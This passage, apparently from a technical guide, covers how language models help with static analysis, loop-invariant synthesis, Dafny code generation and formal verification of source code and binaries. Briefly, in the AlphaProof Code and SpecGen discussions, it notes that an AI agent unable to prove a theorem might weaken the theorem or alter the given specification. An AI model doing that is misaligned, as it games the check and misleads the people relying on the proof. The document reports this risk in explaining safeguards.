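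They tried two prompts, each with a worked example. In the compositional one, the model goes through the program statement by statement, works out how each changes the abstract state, and repeats each loop until the state is stable. In the other, the model first writes equations like the five above, one for every program point, and then solves them using a worklist, a list of points whose states may still change. It takes a point off the list, recomputes its state and, if the state has changed, puts the points that depend on it back on the list. It stops when the list is empty.

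Counting only the programs where a model got everything right, the two strongest of the four main models did as follows:

| Model | All equations correct | All states sound, equation prompt | All states sound, compositional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 of 22 | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| GPT-4o | 19 of 22 | 8 of 22 | 13 of 22 |

The models could set up the equations almost perfectly but often failed to solve them. The clearest case is deep-nested.c, which has six nested loops and 33 program points. Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 Nemotron each wrote all 33 equations correctly. Gemini then found 21 sound states and Llama found 4, while GPT-4o never reached a final answer. When models gave no final answer with this prompt, it was mostly because they kept putting points back on the worklist after the states at those points had stopped changing.

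Even the good scores don't show that the intervals were tight. A model that answered (−∞, ∞) for every variable would have got full marks, because that interval includes every possible value.

Mitchell and colleagues also gave four of the harder programs to two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Both models found every state on three of the programs with either prompt. On deep-nested.c with the equation prompt, R1 got 31 of the 33 states right but o1 got only 8. R1 also found every state on two programs even though it had written three wrong equations for each. A wrong equation can still lead to a sound state if it makes an interval too wide. It's also possible that R1 didn't use its equations to find the states.

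The errors fell into three groups. Models left out operations, as when GPT-4o omitted widening after a long series of passes. They also applied operations in the wrong order. R1, for example, sometimes applied one before reaching the statement it belonged to. Finally, models gave states that the prescribed steps could not have produced, which Mitchell and colleagues call short-circuiting. In the loop that counts to 6, for example, a model told to use widening might answer [0, 6]. That answer is accurate and more precise than the one the procedure gives, but the model must have reached it some other way.

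Newer models show a similar gap between knowing the rules and applying them. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) tested models on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. A judge model rated the wrong answers, and those from the stronger models scored above 4 out of 5 for understanding the terminology and the output format. These models failed because they lost track of the current state over many steps.

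### Leaving the analysis to an analyser

An interval analyser would solve the equations for `total` instantly and would always widen where needed. As with traces, it makes sense to leave the computation to the tool and use the model to supply what the tool lacks, often context. A static analyser run on one function of a large system may have no information about what values the function's callers can pass, so it warns about errors that can never happen.

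*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tests this division of labour on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. For each warning, a model wrote a small harness, which is extra code that supplies the missing context. An analyser based on abstract interpretation then checked whether the error could occur. This removed 78 to 102 of the false alarms, depending on the model, without losing a confirmed bug. Every model missed confirmed bugs when it judged the warnings itself.

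In *ABSINT-AI*, Wang et al. put the model inside the analyser, where it can use information that the formal rules ignore, such as variable names. They report up to 70% fewer false positives while keeping the guarantee that the analyser never misses a bug. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), models write part of the analyser itself, the transfer functions for analysing neural networks, and a solver checks that each function is sound for every possible input state. Each function needs checking only once, before anyone uses the analyser, whereas intervals that a model computes in its answer need checking every time.

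### The three conditions on an invariant

The interval result for `total`, i ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0, is also a loop invariant. To prove a property with an invariant, we have to show that the invariant is true when the loop starts, that each pass through the body preserves it, and that it implies the property once the loop has ended.

Here both variables start at 0, so the first condition holds. In the body, i becomes i + 1, which is at least 1, and s becomes s + i + 1, which is also at least 1, so the second condition holds too. At the exit, s ≥ 0 is exactly what we wanted to prove. Other candidates for the same proof fail in different ways:

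| Candidate | True at the start? | Preserved by the body? | Sufficient at the exit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≥ 0 | Yes | No: i = −2, s = 0 becomes i = −1, s = −1 | Yes |
| i ≥ 0 | Yes | Yes | No: it allows s = −1 |
| i ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2s = i(i+1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row most often confuses people. The statement s ≥ 0 is true in every run, but the proof fails because the counterexample starts from i = −2. No run reaches that state, but the candidate doesn't rule it out. Adding i ≥ 0 to the candidate excludes it. A statement that passes all three checks is called an inductive invariant, and a rejected candidate may be true but not inductive.

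We can guess the equation in the last row from the trace of total(4). At each loop test, 2s is 0, 2, 6, 12 and 20, or 0×1, 1×2, 2×3, 3×4 and 4×5, which suggests 2s = i(i+1). One trace can't prove this for every run, so we use the three conditions to do that.

### Propose and check

*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) points out that no algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program. Checking a proposed invariant is much easier, and for simple arithmetic a solver can usually do it automatically. This suits language models, because a wrong guess wastes some time but cannot produce a false proof.

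As the earlier proof showed, the equation 2s = i(i+1) proves the postcondition of `total` only when combined with the bound i ≤ n. If the model proposes only the equation, the solver returns a counterexample such as n = 0, i = 1, s = 1, where the loop has ended and the equation holds, but the postcondition fails because 2s is 2 and n(n+1) is 0. The pipeline sends these values back to the model. If the model then adds i ≤ n, the verifier accepts the proof. If the model never finds an invariant that works, we can't tell whether the postcondition is false or the model failed to find a suitable invariant.

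Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, tested how well models from 2024 generate and fix invariants on 210 problems. With 50 attempts per problem, GPT-4o found a correct invariant for 40% of them from a plain prompt and for 49% when the prompt also explained what an invariant must satisfy. With two solved examples of similar problems in place of those instructions, it found one for 76%. Some of that gain may come from examples that are nearly identical to the problem. In one pair printed in the paper, the example and the problem differ only in the postcondition. Using both examples and instructions gave 78%, but that figure excludes the 53% of prompts that were too long for the model.

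GPT-4o was much worse at repairs, fixing 6% of its wrong invariants when told which condition had failed and 16% when also given the values from the counterexample. Some of the successful repairs only removed a stray word.

Splitting the task into its three conditions didn't help either. GPT-4o wrote candidates for each condition separately and then tried to combine them, which solved at most 8% of the problems. A statement that meets one condition may be useless for the others. For example, "true" holds at the start of any loop, and the postcondition is always sufficient at the exit. The middle condition was the hardest, with a 15% success rate, compared with 45% for the start and 40% for the exit.

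Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the model more specific feedback in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*. When a condition fails, their tool, LORIS, prompts the model to prove it step by step in ordinary language. A second session translates each step into logical implications, and a solver checks all of them, so one proof can reveal several errors. For `total`, the model might write "the loop has ended, so i = n". The solver would reject this because n ≤ i does not imply i = n, and the missing bound, i ≤ n, would then be easy to spot.

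With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs in at least one of five runs. It solved 140 of these only after feedback, because the model's first guess was wrong in every run. An earlier tool that sends back counterexamples solved 414 programs with the same model and used about half as many tokens as LORIS. LORIS did badly when the model was wrong about the loop as a whole. In one case, the proof depended on a branch never running, but the model kept revising its reasoning about that branch.

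The feedback can also become training data. In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) took 1,600 verified programs and made mutants of their invariants in 26 ways, for instance by dropping a clause or changing < to ≤. Each training example pairs a broken invariant and the verifier's error message with the correct invariant. On 472 test programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, fine-tuning raised the share that a small Gemma model could verify in one attempt from 8.1% to 50.8%, and the share for a small Qwen model from 9.3% to 53.6%.

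Those figures come from training on both the broken invariants and simpler examples in which the invariant was missing. Gemma reached 44.3% with the simpler examples alone, so most of the improvement didn't require the broken invariants. Giving the fine-tuned models up to five attempts with feedback added at most about three percentage points, so they had learned to write better first guesses more than to repair bad ones.

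*LimICE* (2026) alternates between the model and an older learning algorithm. It builds an invariant one piece at a time, and when the model can't find the next piece, the algorithm tries to construct it from the counterexamples collected so far.

### Working backwards from the postcondition

The weakest precondition of a piece of code is the most general condition that guarantees a given postcondition, provided the code finishes. For an assignment, we get it by substitution. If we want s ≥ 0 after `s = s + i`, we need s + i ≥ 0 before it. For several statements in a row, we start with the last and work backwards.

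King, Koutavas and Kovács (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, had a model find invariants this way. For `total` with n ≥ 0, the steps would be:

1. Start from the postcondition, 2s = n(n+1). There is no code between the loop and the return statement, so this must hold when the loop ends.
2. Propose an invariant, such as 2s = i(i+1) and i ≤ n.
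3. Compute its weakest precondition for the loop body. Replacing s with s + i gives 2(s+i) = i(i+1) and i ≤ n. Replacing i with i + 1 then gives 2(s+i+1) = (i+1)(i+2) and i + 1 ≤ n.
4. Check that the invariant and n > i together imply this. Subtracting 2(i+1) from both sides of the equation leaves 2s = i(i+1), which is the invariant. For integers, n > i means the same as i + 1 ≤ n.
5. Check that the invariant and n ≤ i together imply the postcondition. They do, because i must equal n.
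6. If either check fails, revise the invariant and go back to step 3.
7. Treat the invariant as the postcondition of the code before the loop. With i and s both set to 0, it becomes 0 = 0 and 0 ≤ n, which the precondition n ≥ 0 guarantees.

If a program has several loops, the model starts with the last one, and each invariant becomes the goal for the code before it. The model does every step itself, including the checks. A Java verifier then tests the finished invariants, and the model has up to five attempts to repair them using the verifier's counterexamples.

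King and colleagues ran this with OpenAI's o4-mini on 150 Java programs and on 10 harder ones with between 2 and 12 loops each:

| Method | 150 programs | 10 harder programs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly for invariants | 66.4% | 14% |
| Backward method, no repairs | 84.7% | 40% |
| Backward method with repairs | 99.5% | 62% |

Part of the improvement comes from more attempts. If asked directly five times, the model would have solved about 91% of the 150 programs at least once, and a verifier can pick the attempt that works. The structure probably matters more on the harder programs, where the model has to keep several loops consistent.

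The model also evaluated its own invariants poorly. In 94% of the failures on the harder programs, it ran out of attempts while checking and revising its invariants, so the verifier never tested them. On five of the 150 programs, the backward method without repairs failed every time because the invariant was false at the start of the loop. The model detected this error in step 7, but the method did not allow it to go back, and only the verifier's feedback led to a correct invariant.

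### Symbolic execution and loops with branches

Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of input values. For each path through the program, it records a path condition, which is the condition inputs must meet to follow that path. If the loop in `total` never runs, the path condition is n ≤ 0 and the result is 0. One pass requires n = 1 and gives 1, and two passes require n = 2 and give 3. Each answer is exact, but every positive n has its own path, so the list never ends. An invariant solves this because it holds after any number of passes. A natural combination is for the symbolic executor to handle branches and straight-line code and for the model to propose an invariant for each loop.

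Path conditions can also help the model find the invariant. Some loops behave differently in different phases, for example by adding 1 to w while x < z and subtracting 2 afterwards. The invariant must describe every phase, and models often get one phase right and another wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, list the conditions for each path through the loop body and ask the model about one path at a time. They join the answers with "or" and send the result to a solver. A counterexample usually belongs to one path, so the model can repair only that part.

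Using GPT-5.1, Wang and colleagues' method solved 35 of 54 such programs, against 29 for the next best tool with a language model, 22 for the best tool without one, and 18 for LORIS. Without the targeted repairs, it solved only 27. Many of the programs it couldn't solve choose a branch by checking a remainder, for example to test whether a number is even, which makes the loop keep switching between phases.

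The advantage is much smaller on ordinary numerical loops. The method solved 355 of 366 standard programs, but UAutomizer, which uses no language model, solved 321 and took about a fifth of the time on average. For loops like the one in `total`, a pipeline should probably try a conventional tool first and call a model only when that fails.

Symbolic execution can also supply training data. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 C verification tasks. Most models reliably confirmed properties that were true, but many were much worse at detecting violations, especially in longer programs. To address this, the researchers ran a symbolic execution engine on open-source code and trained Qwen3-8B on the traces. Their results are a good reason not to rely on a model's answer that a property holds, since models tend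 to answer that way.

### What an accepted invariant proves

When a verifier accepts an invariant, the postcondition holds for every run that terminates, even if the invariant was a guess. This assumes that the verifier is correct and that its arithmetic matches the real program's.

The specification must also stay the same. King and colleagues compared their method with SpecGen, an older tool that writes whole specifications, and found that it changed the given preconditions or postconditions in about 68% of the programs. A proof of an altered specification may be valid but answer a different question. King and Koutavas prevent this by letting the model write only the invariants. Even then, the proof shows no more than the postcondition says. If the postcondition for `total` were only that the result is a whole number, the invariant "true" would pass. (A later section covers how to measure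 the strength of a property.)

Verifying an invariant reveals little about how the model found it. The formula for the sum of the first n integers is in many textbooks, so a model could write 2s = i(i+1) without analysing the loop. The backward method produces more written reasoning, but the verifier checks only the final invariants. King and colleagues assume that if these are correct, the preconditions along the way probably are too. R1 reached sound states after writing wrong equations, which suggests that this assumption isn't always safe.

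LORIS does check the model's intermediate reasoning, but it sometimes mistranslates the steps. When Li and colleagues examined 108 translated steps by hand, 90 matched what the model had written. The model also writes its proof only after its invariant has failed, so the proof may justify the invariant after the fact rather than record how the model arrived at it.

For a question like whether `total` can return a negative number, a pipeline can avoid this problem by reporting the verifier's result instead of asking the model.

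## Translating code into a verification language

A verifier can check an invariant only if it can read the program around it, and most verifiers can't read Python. The program therefore needs a version in a verification language such as Dafny, Lean or Rocq. A code model can help in two ways. It can write a new program in a verification language, which a compiler turns into Python or another ordinary language once the verifier has accepted it. Or it can take existing code and write a formal model of it, which is a description in a verification language about which we can prove theorems. (In this section "formal model" always has that meaning, and "language model" means the AI.)

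If a program is written in Dafny from the start, a compiler generates the code that people run from the source that was verified. If the code came first, only the translation connects it to the proof, and when a language model wrote that translation, it is usually the weakest part of the argument that the code is correct.

### Writing the program in Dafny first

Here is `total` in Dafny:

```
method Total(n: int) returns (s: int)
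  requires n >= 0
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while n > i
    invariant i <= n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, the `ensures` line is the postcondition, and the invariants are the bound and the equation from the earlier proof. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) explains that Dafny translates the method into a simpler language called Boogie before it derives the formulas for its solver, Z3. By default, Dafny also requires evidence that every loop ends, which Hoare's triples do not. The compiler can then produce C#, Java, JavaScript, Go or Python, and in recent versions Rust. The compiler leaves out the preconditions, postconditions and invariants, which only the verifier needs.

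Amazon wrote authorization and encryption logic for its cloud services in Dafny and put the Java generated from it into production, according to *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024).

Dafny suits language models because the solver does most of the proving. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that the language model often needs to add only short annotations, such as the two invariants above, rather than a long proof. The model still has to write both the code that runs and the annotations, tasks that *AxDafny* (2026) calls program synthesis and proof synthesis. When Dafny rejects an attempt, the code or the annotations could be wrong. For example, Dafny would reject `Total` without the line `invariant i <= n`, even though the program is correct. For some failures, Dafny can return a concrete counterexample,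 which helps identify where the problem is.

Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*, built a chatbot that writes Python in this way without ever showing the user any Dafny. It is based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and works as follows:

1. The user describes the task in ordinary language.
2. The language model writes a Dafny specification and describes it back to the user in ordinary language.
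3. The user corrects the description until both sides agree.
4. The language model writes a Dafny program that should meet the specification, with the invariants and assertions that the proof needs.
5. Dafny's verifier accepts the program or returns errors, and the language model tries again until an attempt succeeds.
6. Dafny generates extra unit tests, and its compiler translates the program into Python.

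The weak point is step 3, because the user approves a paraphrase of the Dafny program, while the verifier uses the program itself. To check that the two agree, the chatbot has the language model write a second Dafny program from the paraphrase alone and compares it with the original. A language model also makes this comparison, so a match is evidence that the paraphrase is accurate but not proof.

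The paper's demonstration shows how this can go wrong. In the "fibfib" sequence, each number is the sum of the previous three. The researchers deliberately put a typo in the request, writing fibfib(n−4) instead of fibfib(n−3) as the third term of the sum. That definition breaks at n = 3, which would need fibfib(−1). The language model fixed this by adding a starting value, fibfib(3) = 1, and the result passed verification even though it defined a different sequence. The user could catch the mistake only because the summary included the extra starting value.

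The prototype found a program that Dafny accepted for 144 of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, and 127 of these programs passed all the tests. That is 77% of the tasks, compared with 86% when Claude wrote Python directly. Li and colleagues calculate that using direct Python whenever the prototype finds nothing would give about 88%, roughly three more programs than direct Python alone. These results are for a 2024 language model that had been trained on little Dafny. At the time, GitHub had over 15 million repositories containing Python and 409 containing Dafny.

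The 17 programs that Dafny accepted but that failed the tests are more interesting. About half of them used a wrong algorithm, which a strong enough specification would have ruled out. One of the examples in the prompt suggests how this can happen. It asks for the position of the first 13 in a list, and its Dafny version has a signature, a comment and some test cases but no postcondition. For a method like that, Dafny proves little more than that it finishes without a run-time error. (A later section describes an audit showing that accepted Dafny files may prove very little.)

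The other failures came from ambiguous requests or from mismatches between Dafny and Python. A Python list can hold a number, a string and `None`, but a Dafny list can only hold values of one type, so the programmer has to wrap mixed values in a custom type. After compilation, the wrapped values no longer equal the plain Python ones, so a test that compares them fails. Li and colleagues consider this one of the main obstacles to the approach.

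The compiled Python is also hard to read, so the chatbot uses a language model to tidy it up, but doesn't check that the tidied version behaves the same. For the benchmark, the researchers instead used the compiler's output with a few adjustments. Even without the tidying, users must trust that the compiler and the verifier give a Dafny program the same meaning. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) presents a compiler and a formula generator that have both been proved correct, apparently the first for Dafny.

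### Lifting existing code

Existing code is often written in a language with no verifier. Verified lifting translates such code into a domain-specific language, a small language designed for one kind of work, such as processing large tables. Older lifting tools relied on handwritten rules or searched through many candidate translations. In LLMLift, the tool presented in *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs* (2024), a language model proposes the translation and a solver proves it equivalent to the original code.

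Suppose the target language has an operator `sum_to(k)`, which adds up the whole numbers from 1 to k and gives 0 when k is 0. For `total`, the method works like this:

1. The prompt gives the language model the source code and the meaning of each operator in the target language.
2. The language model proposes a translation, `total(n) = sum_to(max(n, 0))`.
3. It also proposes an invariant that connects the loop to the translation, in this case s = sum_to(i) and 0 ≤ i ≤ max(n, 0).
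4. The solver checks the usual three conditions. The one at the exit is now that the loop's result equals the translation.
5. If a check fails, the language model tries again. If they all succeed, fixed rules write the translation in the target language's own syntax.

The exit condition works for every n. If n is 0 or more, i = n when the loop ends, as in the earlier proof. If n is negative, max(n, 0) is 0, so i and the result are both 0. The proof therefore covers total(−7), which the precondition in the Dafny version excludes. The proof is also much stronger than passing tests, the standard used for the compiler translations in an earlier section.

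Lifting works best when the target language has a few operators with simple definitions. Databases and messaging protocols have no such language, so people usually write a formal model in Lean, Rocq or TLA+ (a language for describing concurrent systems) and prove particular properties of it. In both cases, the solver or proof checker works on a mathematical version of the program. If that version gets an operation wrong, the conclusion of a valid proof can be false for the real code.

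### A true theorem about the wrong function

This function puts a number k into one of m slots:

```
def slot(k, m):
    return k % m
```

Someone wants to prove that the result is never negative. A language model might translate the function into Lean and prove the theorem like this:

```
def slot (k m : Int) : Int := k % m

theorem slot_nonneg (k m : Int) (h : m ≠ 0) : 0 ≤ slot k m :=
  Int.emod_nonneg k h
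```

The translation keeps every symbol, and Lean accepts the proof. But in Python, slot(7, −3) returns −2.

Both languages split k into m × q + r, where q is a whole number and r is the remainder. They choose q differently. Python rounds the exact quotient down, so 7 divided by −3, which is about −2.33, becomes −3, and the remainder is 7 − 9 = −2. Lean chooses the q that keeps the remainder from being negative, in this case −2, so the remainder is 7 − 6 = 1. Rust has a third convention and rounds the quotient towards zero:

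| Expression | Python | Lean integers | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 % 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 % (−3) | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| (−7) % 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| (−7) % (−3) | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Python and Lean give different results for k % m when m is negative and doesn't divide k. They also differ when m is zero, so 7 % 0 is an error in Python but 7 in Lean.

Dafny's remainder follows the same convention as Lean's, so when Dafny compiles to Python, it translates `%` into a helper function call instead of Python's `%`. The output is correct but ugly, and a language model asked to make it more readable could easily put `%` back. The proof would then no longer apply to the code.

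Number types cause similar trouble. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction on them stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. In Python, the mutant of `total` that replaces `s = s + i` with `s = s - i` returns −10 for total(4). If a language model translates this mutant using natural numbers, the translation hides the bug because total(4) becomes 0, and Lean will accept a proof that the result is never negative.

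*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case from a benchmark called FaithformBench. A language model had to formalise a deliberately false claim, that if 3^x is 5, then 3^(x+2) is 51. (The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number. But 3^x is never 5 for any natural number x, so the assumption is impossible, and Lean can prove anything from an impossible assumption, including the false claim.

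Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification, a software verification company, argue that a machine-checked proof shows only that a theorem follows from particular definitions and assumptions. The proof checker can't check whether the definitions match the code or whether the theorem is the one people wanted proved. If a language model writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, errors in either can go unnoticed.

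In SysMoBench, which tests language models on describing real systems in TLA+, the descriptions scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for conformance to the actual code. The benchmark's evidence suggests that language models often write down what such a system usually does instead of reading the code they are given. When the benchmark's team asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data in agreement, Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. In a description of another system, ZooKeeper, the language model kept old votes that the real code overwrites.

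Humans who write formal models face the same problem. Category Labs, which is verifying the implementation of the Monad blockchain, found that proofs about a design can catch errors in the design but miss bugs where the implementation differs from it.

### Four ways to connect the proof to the code

The most thorough remedy is an equivalence proof, which shows that the code and the formal model give the same result for every input. For `slot`, the proof would fail, and a solver could return k = 7 and m = −3 as a counterexample. An equivalence proof requires a formal definition of the source language, which someone has to write and check. The best-known proof that covers actual code is for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, and it took experts years. If a formal model of a protocol leaves out details on purpose, strict equivalence is the wrong goal, and the proof has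 to show that the model allows everything relevant that the implementation can do.

Differential fuzzing takes much less work. It runs the code and the formal model on the same generated inputs and compares the results. For `slot`, random positive and negative integers would expose the difference within a few tries. But someone who thinks of m as a number of slots might generate only positive values, and then the two versions would always agree. If m is always positive in practice, the better fix may be to change the theorem by adding m > 0 as a precondition, which makes it true in both languages as long as every caller respects it.

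Another option is a translation tool with fixed rules, such as Aeneas, which translates a safe subset of Rust into Lean. A tool for Python would need a rule that turns `%` into `Int.fmod`, a Lean function that computes the remainder by rounding the quotient down, as Python does. Tolmach and Klaus prefer this approach for proofs about implementations because mistakes are easier to fix. Correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it, whereas a language model can make a different mistake each time. Developers can also prove the rules correct one by one, as CompCert's developers did for a C compiler.

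Even when a tool translates the code, readers must still take a lot on trust. The Ethereum Foundation lists what its proofs about SP1 depend on. SP1 is a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. One tool extracts SP1's rules from Rust into Lean, and another extracts the official description of the RISC-V processor design into Lean. Readers must trust both tools, the processor description, the theorem statements and any axioms behind them. Anyone who runs the Lean version must also trust Lean's runtime.

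*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow found by fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had been verified in Lean. The faulty code was in Lean's runtime, which the proof about zlib did not cover.

Working from the compiled binary avoids several of these problems. The formal model describes the processor instead of the programming language, and the proof is about the machine instructions that run. If the compiler introduced a bug, the proof would fail. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) adds that one model of the processor works for programs in many languages and is smaller than a complete model of a source language would be. A statically linked binary also includes its libraries and runtime, so a proof about the whole binary covers them too.

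The method is poorly suited to Python because Python functions normally run inside an interpreter. A proof about the binary would have to cover the machine code of the whole interpreter, even to answer a question about one line of Python.

| Remedy | Would it expose slot(7, −3)? | What we still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence proof | Yes, because the proof fails | The formal definition of Python |
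| Same inputs for both versions | Only if some inputs have a negative m | That untested inputs behave like the tested ones |
| Translation by a tool | Yes, if its rule for `%` is right | The tool's rules |
| Proof about the binary | Yes, but only with the interpreter included | The formal model of the processor and operating system |

Differential fuzzing is the right first check for most pipelines. It takes little work, applies to any formal model that can run, and would have caught every mismatch in the table of remainders. Tolmach and Klaus recommend it for translation tools as well, because each bug it finds leads to a permanent fix.

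### Proofs about compiled code in 2026

Until recently, proving anything about a large binary took too much expert work to be practical. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

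The specifications came from existing tests. All 123 libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a short program that takes any sequence of bytes and passes it to the library. The fuzzer runs this program on huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes. The specification uses the same program but requires that no input cause a crash, not just the inputs tried, so no one has to work out what each library should do.

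EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs covering 239 fuzz tests. They show that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs hold within a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or around 33 lines per machine instruction. Rocq checks the proofs, which are too long for anyone to read, but people still need to read the specification and the formal model of the processor and operating system.

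Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML. These finds are strong evidence that the proofs do more than repeat the fuzzing, even though the specifications came from the same tests.

The property is still weak. A library can return the wrong answer for every input without crashing, and the mutant of `total` that subtracts instead of adding would pass. According to OpenNET, Anthropic went further in at least one case and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. A specification like that defines what the output should be, but few libraries have such a precise standard.

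The choice of processor is another limit. Most desktop computers and servers run x86 or Arm code, and a proof about a RISC-V binary does not rule out a compiler bug that affects only the x86 version. Leip notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. Leip's team has proved the behaviour of one x86 program running as a Linux process from start to finish. They believe this is the first published proof of its kind.

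Google DeepMind worked with less code but tried to prove much stronger properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the 64-bit Arm machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. One AI agent wrote specifications in Lean under human guidance, and a team of other agents searched for proofs without human help. Lean then had to accept each proof against the specification that people had approved, because an agent that can't prove a theorem might otherwise make the theorem easier.

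The properties concern what an attacker can learn or do. One is forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys doesn't expose earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes secure again after a break-in. Fuzzing can't test properties like these directly, because a program that leaks a key may still run normally.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor rules. A team could review the trusted part, though 26,000 lines is still a lot to get right. Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the process took four weeks and that people had to review about 1% of the code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs apply to a test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions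 and messages, not to the whole library.

DeepMind also tested whether the specifications could detect real bugs by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the copy was insecure. This works like a mutant test and is good evidence that the specifications have some strength, but two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew about both in advance.

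### Using proofs to find bugs

A formal model can be useful even if nobody has shown that it matches the code. Tolmach and Klaus are sceptical of proofs about unreviewed formal models, but they still call AI with formal methods an excellent way to find bugs. In their example, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the order in which parallel tasks run).

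Using a formal model to find bugs works because a bug is easy to confirm. If an attempted proof fails for `slot(7, −3)`, a developer can run the Python function with those values and see that it returns −2. The bug is real even if the formal model is inaccurate elsewhere. A successful proof has no comparable test, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the translation. An inaccurate formal model can also hide bugs, as the Lean version of `slot` does, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is correct.

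Writing the formal model may reveal bugs before anyone proves anything. For example, to describe a queue that several tasks share, the writer has to decide whether memory allocation can fail and which operations other tasks can interrupt. Programmers often leave such assumptions unstated, and bugs tend to come from them. The finished formal model can also serve as a reference for fuzzing later versions of the code.

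Proofs about the code itself can find bugs that a formal model of the design would miss. Some C++ operations have undefined behaviour, so the language places no limits on what the program may do next. Category Labs found an instance of undefined behaviour while verifying part of Monad's storage code, after an ordinary review by Claude had missed it. A formal model of the storage design would probably have left out the operation that caused it, because undefined behaviour comes from C++ rather than the design.

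Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from the label "formally verified", because people use it for very different things. It could describe the proof about `slot` in Lean, the no-crash proofs for 123 libraries or the security proofs for libsignal. A pipeline that reports a proof should therefore also report the exact theorem, whether it applies to a formal model, the source code or the binary, and how its connection to the actual program was checked.

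## Asking for an argument made of checkable claims

A proof about a program needs a formal definition of the programming language, and such definitions rarely cover everything in a large repository. The repository may mix several languages with frameworks nobody has formalised and libraries whose source code is missing. A model asked about such code usually gives an argument in ordinary language. That argument can still consist of separate claims, each naming a file, a line and a behaviour, so that a person or a program can check them one at a time. To get such claims, researchers can make the model fill in a template before it answers, or let it answer freely and then translate its explanation into logical facts.

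### A template for the argument

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) designed templates for agents, which are language models that can search and read a repository over many steps. They call the method semi-formal reasoning because the template fixes the sections of the argument, but the agent writes them in ordinary language. The main task is to decide whether two patches (sets of changes to a repository) are equivalent, meaning that every test in the repository gives the same result with both. The agent can read the tests but cannot run them.

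Suppose one patch keeps the loop in `total` and another replaces it with a formula. A completed template, slightly shortened, could look like this:

```
DEFINITION: Two patches are equivalent if each test either
  passes with both or fails with both.
PREMISES:
  P1: Patch 1 keeps the loop.
  P2: Patch 2 replaces the loop with return n * (n + 1) // 2.
  P3: The tests are total(4) == 10 and total(-7) == 0.
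CLAIMS:
  total(4) == 10
    Patch 1: PASS, because the loop ends with s = 10.
    Patch 2: PASS, because 4 * 5 // 2 is 10.
    SAME
  total(-7) == 0
    Patch 1: PASS, because the loop never starts.
    Patch 2: FAIL, because -7 * -6 // 2 is 21.
    DIFFERENT
COUNTEREXAMPLE: total(-7) == 0 passes only with Patch 1.
CONCLUSION: The patches are not equivalent.
```

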